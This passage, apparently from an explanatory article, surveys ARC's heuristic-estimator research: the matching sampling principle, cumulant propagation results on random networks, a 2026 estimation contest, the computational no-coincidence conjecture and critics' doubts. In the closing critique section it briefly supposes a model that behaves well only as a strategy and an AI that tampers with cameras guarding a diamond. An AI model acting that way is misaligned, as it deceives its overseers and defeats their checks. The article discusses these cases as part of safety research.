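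The other problem was the permanent of a matrix, a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs. Linear regression on three predictors produces an accurate estimator, but it sometimes gives a negative estimate for a matrix of positive numbers, whose permanent must be positive. A more natural estimator based on the same predictors avoids this mistake but is not accurate. An accurate estimator can therefore still give the kind of impossible answer that cumulant propagation gives for squares. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the accuracy approach was unlikely to succeed.

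### The matching sampling principle

ARC's 2025 progress report, *Competing with sampling*, describes how ARC changed its goal to matching or beating random sampling at estimating a neural network's average output. ARC had previously lacked a benchmark for judging when an estimate was good enough.

The report gives an example of how knowing a network's structure could help. Suppose a program flags an AI model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the structure of the model and the program shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is about 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability directly by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ trials, while estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million.

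The matching sampling principle is a conjecture that such an approach can always do at least as well as sampling. For every network architecture there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the network's parameters a short explanation π, such that for any error tolerance ε:

- the estimator takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs;
- its squared error is no larger than one would expect from averaging those 1/ε² outputs;
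- it is "mechanistic".

This has a loophole, because the explanation π could contain the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the network's input into two parts, c and x. The estimator has to give the network's average output over x for a randomly chosen c, and π cannot depend on c. Averaged over c, the estimator's error only has to match that of sampling.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but uses it to mean roughly what the 2022 paper called "deductive". In a 2026 overview of ARC's research, written as a personal view, one of its researchers adds that a mechanistic estimator may choose at random which inputs to examine, but cannot assume that the rest behave the same way.

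ARC uses an example to show why a mechanistic estimator might keep up with sampling. A circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a naive argument predicts 50%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 trials. If reused inputs cause the difference, the explanation given to the estimator can identify the correlation. If only the first ten bits matter and the 49% is an accident, the explanation can specify those bits and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations. In cases like this, a mechanistic estimator that uses less computation may do only slightly better than sampling, which is why the general principle is only to match sampling.

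ARC does not compare the principle with its own six conditions from 2022, but the two clearly differ. The presumption of independence remains central to the methods. ARC no longer requires linearity or constant expectations, although cumulant propagation satisfies both. Nor does it require respect for proofs, so an estimator may return an impossible value as long as its average error is small enough. The conditions on irrelevant, repeated and reordered arguments barely apply when each network comes with one explanation.

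The principle also avoids the problem of cherry-picked arguments, without solving it, by dropping the 2022 test's requirement that an estimate withstand misleading arguments. ARC thinks the estimator can rely on the explanation without checking it, especially in a version of the principle where a second program builds the explanation while the network trains. A solution to that version would guarantee accurate estimates, on average over training runs, even if the estimator could not verify the explanation.

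### Results on random problems

ARC first succeeded under the new goal with a geometric problem. Given k random directions, it estimated the chance that another random direction lies within 90 degrees of all of them. The algorithm adds one direction at a time and replaces the running result with the best low-degree polynomial approximation. ARC extended the method to estimate how often random logical formulas are true and to estimate the permanents of matrices whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. It later described these as problems about ["expectations of random products"].

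The most detailed results are on neural networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights and normally distributed inputs. MLPs are simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed function to each number in the result. Its algorithm uses the weights of one network to estimate that network's average output without running any inputs through it.

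The method is cumulant propagation with several improvements. One handles cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. A neuron's covariance with itself stays about the same size as the network gets wider, while its covariance with another neuron shrinks, so careless approximations of the repeated terms make the estimate inaccurate. The improvements make the squared error fall in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of neurons per layer and K is the largest order of cumulant tracked. Without them, the error stops falling as the network gets wider.

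Wu and colleagues proved that when the error tolerance ε is small enough, their best algorithm needs about n/ε² steps, while sampling needs n²/ε². The proof covers networks of fixed depth whose activation functions are polynomials. In experiments they used the more common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and obtained the true averages from about 17 billion samples per network. At a width of 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

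Cumulant propagation did particularly well on rare events, which were part of ARC's original motive. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a network's final value, before its last activation function, exceeded 3. With the same amount of compute, sampling could use 5,695 inputs. It did worse than always guessing zero for any event rarer than 1 in 5,695, while cumulant propagation kept its relative error under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that.

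These networks have random weights, so they have no learned structure for an argument to explain, and the estimator works without any advice. The results therefore test how well cumulants carry information through a network, but not whether arguments can improve an estimate. ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer. It did not expect cumulant propagation to work there, because training can make the high-order cumulants the largest. On the general problem of using structure as advice, the 2026 overview of ARC's research said there was not yet "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

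### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Depth remained a problem even for random networks, and in May 2026 ARC opened a public contest to improve on its algorithms. Entrants had to estimate the average outputs of random networks, starting with networks that had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each. AIcrowd, which ran the contest, set a computing budget large enough to sample roughly 33,000 inputs per network. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, though ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid it.

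The networks became harder as the contest went on. The entrant jamesrahenry described Phase 1 networks with 32 layers. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a post on the contest's forum, a rescore when that phase closed removed the two leading entries, whose errors were lower than any published technique could explain. AIcrowd scheduled the final results for 1 October 2026.

One Phase 2 entry suggests that sampling may still be useful for deep networks. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an estimator for networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. The estimator combines a form of covariance propagation (weighted 75%) with random sampling (weighted 25%), and its public test score was about 25% better than the baseline.

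## How have mathematicians and alignment researchers responded?

Few mathematicians outside ARC have commented publicly on the 2022 paper. Most published responses come from alignment researchers, several of whom have worked at ARC. Much of the discussion concerns Christiano and colleagues' idea, developed in Appendix C, that whatever is true in mathematics is true for a reason, even if nobody can prove it.

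### Does every true statement have a reason?

Suppose that x + 2 were composite for every prime x beyond some huge number. Anyone who kept checking would eventually stop expecting more twin primes, whatever the heuristic argument predicted. Appendix C discusses whether there would have to be an overlooked argument explaining why the twin primes ran out.

An estimator G has heuristic soundness if, for every true statement φ, there is a positive number c such that, whatever arguments Π G has already been given, some further set Π′ makes G(φ | Π, Π′) > c. So even if some arguments push the estimated probability of a true statement down to zero, others can always bring it back above c.

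A probability above zero is a demanding requirement for a property that holds for every whole number. If the estimator gives each number an independent 99% chance of having the property, the chance that all of them have it is zero. A sound estimator therefore needs an argument that each number's chance approaches 1 quickly as the numbers grow.

Some estimators are sound for uninteresting reasons. For example, an estimator could follow the longest argument it is given, or assign a statement probability zero only when given a disproof. Christiano and colleagues care about soundness only in a deductive estimator that is reasonable in other ways. They doubt anyone could prove such an estimator sound, because the proof would have to rule out grand coincidences, and they know of no technique that does this for even a single statement.

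They also ask what minimum probability an estimator should assign to true statements. For some true statements k bits long, it can't assign much more than 2⁻ᵏ. For example, a statement might list the first k binary digits of a number whose digits are random, which no estimator can guess better than chance. But if an estimator is well calibrated, the expected number of true statements it assigns a probability below ε × 2⁻ᵏ, counting statements of every length k, is at most ε. A good estimator should therefore assign every true statement of length k a probability of at least ε × 2⁻ᵏ, for some small ε.

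Gödel's incompleteness theorems do not obviously rule out a sound estimator. Self-referential sentences prevent any estimator from becoming certain of every true statement, but soundness doesn't require certainty. The researchers suspect that unprovable truths are common and mostly dull. For example, let f be a complicated function that outputs 0 or 1 with no apparent pattern, and consider the claim that for every N above 100, more than 1% of its first N outputs are 1s. This is almost certainly true, but if f has no structure, there is nothing to base a proof on.

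### The evidence from open problems

Christiano and colleagues base their case for soundness on mathematicians' experience. They believe mathematicians have found at least a heuristic explanation for most of the numerical patterns they have studied closely. They do not think this impression comes from forgetting the failures, since many researchers would find a completely inexplicable pattern extremely interesting.

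Soon after the paper appeared, ARC gave a fuller count behind its 75% estimate, putting the number of number theory conjectures with easy heuristic arguments at about 80 out of roughly 100. About 30 of these follow from Cramér's random model, 9 from less direct uses of random models of the primes, and 8 from counts like the one for Fermat's equation. Another 30 or so have more varied arguments. ARC estimated this last number by sampling conjectures and seeing how often its researchers could find an argument within an hour.

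ARC guessed that the remaining 20 or so also have arguments, but that its researchers would need more than an hour to find them. Its examples included the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which relates the rational points on certain curves to the behaviour of an associated function, and the Grothendieck–Katz p-curvature conjecture, about differential equations. Others were Serre's Conjecture II, the scarcity of solutions to Lehmer's totient problem, and the question of whether finitely many arithmetic progressions with different odd step sizes, all greater than 1, can cover every whole number.

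ARC acknowledged that many people think number theory is unusually well suited to heuristic arguments, which makes it a poor place to look for counterexamples. A harder case for ARC is the Hadamard conjecture in combinatorics, which states that a Hadamard matrix exists for every size divisible by 4. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but according to a researcher who left ARC in January 2025, the group could not find a simple argument for it. ARC was therefore more or less committed to the view that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

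Christiano and colleagues say the best candidate counterexample they know is a different one, the consistency of strong axiom systems. ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory, cannot prove that it is free of contradictions unless it contains one. The default heuristic argument suggests that ZFC is inconsistent, because there are infinitely many possible proofs, and if each has some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost surely will. A sound estimator would need an argument for consistency to counter this one.

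The researchers sketch two arguments that the axioms of ZFC, the standard set theory, are consistent. The first tries to build a collection of sets in which all the axioms hold, by starting with the integers and repeatedly adding larger sets. This works if there is an "inaccessible cardinal", a set too large to build from smaller sets by the usual operations. ZFC cannot prove that one exists, and the researchers have "no idea whatsoever" whether its existence is heuristically plausible.

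The second argument uses the fact that any contradiction in ZFC would involve only finitely many axioms. ZFC can prove each finite set of its axioms consistent, and can also prove that all these proofs exist. An estimator that counted the mere existence of a good argument as evidence might then conclude that ZFC as a whole is consistent. Löb's theorem prevents an ordinary proof system from going from the existence of a proof to the truth of a claim in this way, but does not seem to apply to conclusions that remain open to revision. Christiano and colleagues think they need a clearer idea of how the estimator would work before judging either argument.

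### Gowers's principle and Chebyshev's bias

The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers reached a similar idea by asking why mathematicians believe things they can't prove. For example, they believe that every digit appears equally often in π. Nobody has proved this, but if 11% of the digits were 3s, mathematicians would expect someone to be able to explain why. Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. The Alignment Research Center connected this principle to heuristic arguments in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The connection is the center's own and doesn't mean that Gowers endorses its project.

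Both ARC's post and the 2022 paper use Chebyshev's bias as an example. In 1853, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Of the 24 odd primes below 100, 13 leave 3 and 11 leave 1. As the count continues, remainder 3 is ahead almost all the time, though one might expect the lead to change hands regularly.

The heuristic explanation is that the even split applies to primes and their powers taken together, with the square of a prime counting half as much as a prime. The square of an odd prime always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. These squares take up part of that remainder's share, so more of the primes themselves should leave a remainder of 3. A footnote in the 2022 paper mistakenly says that more leave a remainder of 1. Christiano and colleagues believe that mathematicians took many decades after Chebyshev's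 observation to recognise this argument.

Turning the explanation into a proof requires bounding how much the two counts fluctuate, because the squares have only a small effect and larger fluctuations would hide it. The generalized Riemann hypothesis provides that bound. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which encode how primes are spread among different remainders. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that computer checks of all 175,187 files finished without errors.

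This removes one of the two assumptions behind the usual result that remainder 3 leads more than 99% of the time, on a logarithmic scale. The other assumption is that no whole-number combination of the heights of the relevant L-function's zeros cancels out, except trivially. The new theorems do not cover this, so the 99% figure is still conditional. Mathematicians could explain the bias long before anyone proved the hypothesis that the explanation relied on, as Christiano and colleagues would predict.

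### A conjecture about circuits

Gowers's principle is too informal to prove or refute. In February 2025, ARC published a version for reversible circuits that it had formulated two years earlier. Every gate in a reversible circuit can be run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs.

Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time program V, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

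- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

A circuit that behaved like a random shuffle would be extremely unlikely to have property P. When n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too, so we would expect about 1,000 such outputs. The chance of getting none is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, and in general it is about e to the power of −2ⁿ. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture implies that for every circuit with property P, there is a short piece of advice that can be used to show something unusual about the circuit.

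The 99% is essential because the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP if V had to reject every circuit without property P, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) points out. That would mean every search problem without a solution has a short proof that none exists. Most complexity theorists and ARC think this is false. The weaker version allows V to accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as they have suspicious structure. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the rest has roughly a 1/e chance of having property P. V can accept this circuit because of the unchanged bits, without determining whether it has the property.

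ARC had discarded simpler versions of the conjecture. In one, the coincidence was that a circuit with a single output bit always outputs 1. But many natural kinds of random circuit almost always compute a constant, so the coincidence was not surprising, and V could succeed without advice by trying a few inputs. ARC also proved a version about counting triangles in random networks, but thought it held for an uninteresting reason.

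One of ARC's researchers, who had discussed the conjecture with several professors of theoretical computer science, said that many people in the field think it is false. A common objection is that some things are just true, with no explanation shorter than checking them. For example, there is often no shorter way to explain why a simple program stops after exactly 100 steps than to run it. ARC replied that it doesn't expect ordinary coincidences to have explanations. If 10 bits can specify any one of about 1,000 possibilities, and each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance. The conjecture is about a property so unlikely that no circuit should have it by chance.

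ARC has limited evidence for the conjecture. In the small circuits with property P that it examined, the reason for the property was immediately visible, but this may not hold for larger circuits. ARC also expects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Someone could still refute the conjecture, and ARC says this might lead it to give up its belief that neural networks are explainable and change direction.

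Later in 2025, John Dunbar and the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a setting closer to AI. They showed that very wide neural networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Such networks could replace random reversible circuits in the conjecture. The standard ReLU function meets the zero-average condition only if one subtracts a suitable constant.

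### Doubts about the research agenda

Alignment researchers cared more about how an estimator could be used. The summary written for them a week after the paper recommended the main text and Appendix F to people working on formal verification, ELK or the concepts behind interpretability. It did not call the paper essential for everyone else, and it advised those who hadn't read ARC's ELK report to start there. The summary's author most enjoyed the appendices on deduction and soundness, which are the least related to AI.

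When ARC advertised for theorists in 2023, one reader objected that the paper was ARC's main pitch for this work but left the applications to a final appendix. The reader argued that an open problem isn't automatically worth solving, and saw little reason to drop other work for this one except deference to a vision that ARC had not yet explained. ARC called this a reasonable reaction and promised a better explanation.

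In the meantime, ARC described one use for a heuristic estimator in more detail. Suppose developers have a reliable but slow test for whether a model's actions are catastrophic. A second AI system searches for situations where the model is especially likely to fail the test. The estimator then calculates the probability of failure in those situations, and the developers adjust the model to reduce it. This could cover situations that developers can recognise but can't create in a laboratory. The proposal shows clearly what an estimator would be for, but it assumes that both the estimator and the test exist.

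A mathematician who spent about three months at ARC in 2024 raised the more basic objection that one theory need not cover both number theory and statistics just because independence assumptions often work in each. Cats' coats also vary randomly in predictable ways, and this doesn't call for a theory of statistics and cats. The mathematician suspected ARC of conflating a modest observation with a grand ambition, and still had no satisfactory answer by the end of the stay.

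A conversation with Aaronson about the no-coincidence principle changed the critic's mind. Suppose we want to fully explain why a circuit never outputs five zeros. Part of the reason might be that the circuit checks cases of a theorem, so the explanation would have to include a proof. Another part might be that some output bit depends on only three input bits, which makes it much more likely to be constant by chance. A complete explanation would have to combine logic and statistics. The critic still expected the most ambitious versions of the idea to fail, partly because cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour from anyone without a secret key. The critic also thought that twin primes were a misleading way to introduce the idea to mathematicians.

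The most detailed criticism came in 2025 from a researcher who had left ARC that January after becoming very sceptical of its plans. The researcher reported that people at ARC usually gave the full agenda a 10–20% chance of success, but personally put it at about zero. Mathematicians have used heuristic arguments for centuries without creating a formal language for them, and ARC had not come close to creating one.

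The critic worried even more about facts that a network has picked up from its training data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because people wrote it that way, and no study of the weights will reveal a deeper cause. Any explanation has to leave some of these facts unexplained. But if "the model behaves well when asked to" can also be left unexplained, researchers will miss a model that behaves well only as a strategy. Trying to explain everything wouldn't solve this, because the search might use all its resources deriving the theory of gravity from falling apples and the Moon's orbit, even if the model never connected the two.

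Another difficulty is that AI systems use tools and deal with people. To explain why a shop has food on its shelves, people usually assume that its staff are competent and want to stock them. Similarly, the explanation for why cameras show a diamond would be that the AI guarding it is competent and wants them to show one. That explanation also holds if the AI has tampered with the cameras.

In ARC's first reply, one of its researchers agreed that the plan was extremely ambitious and argued for a nearer goal, a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. The researcher thought such a theory would probably be useful even if the planned applications changed. After further discussion, the researcher accepted that any realistic use in alignment would have to address the question of facts learned from data. ARC had already acknowledged, in reply to a different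 critique, that it had probably spent too much effort on specific conditions for estimators, like those in the 2022 paper.

In 2026, ARC set the bolder goal of explaining everything that happens inside a purely computational system, accepting nothing as a brute fact. If a chess-playing network is 96.2% less likely to beat a given opponent after losing its queen, an estimator should derive that figure from the network's structure, more accurately than by playing out a comparable number of games. ARC also no longer plans to divide a limited search effort among the things worth explaining. Instead, a network with a trillion parameters would get one explanation of about the same size, built up during training, and the estimator would work out unimportant details only when someone asked about them.

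Brute facts would come only from the training data, and ARC would prefer the simplest ones that account for the model's performance. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it should not count as a basic fact about the data. The critic thanked ARC for the update but no longer followed the work closely enough to assess it. ARC admits that the change makes its agenda look much more ambitious. It does not plan to test its treatment of training data until it can explain networks in purely computational settings.
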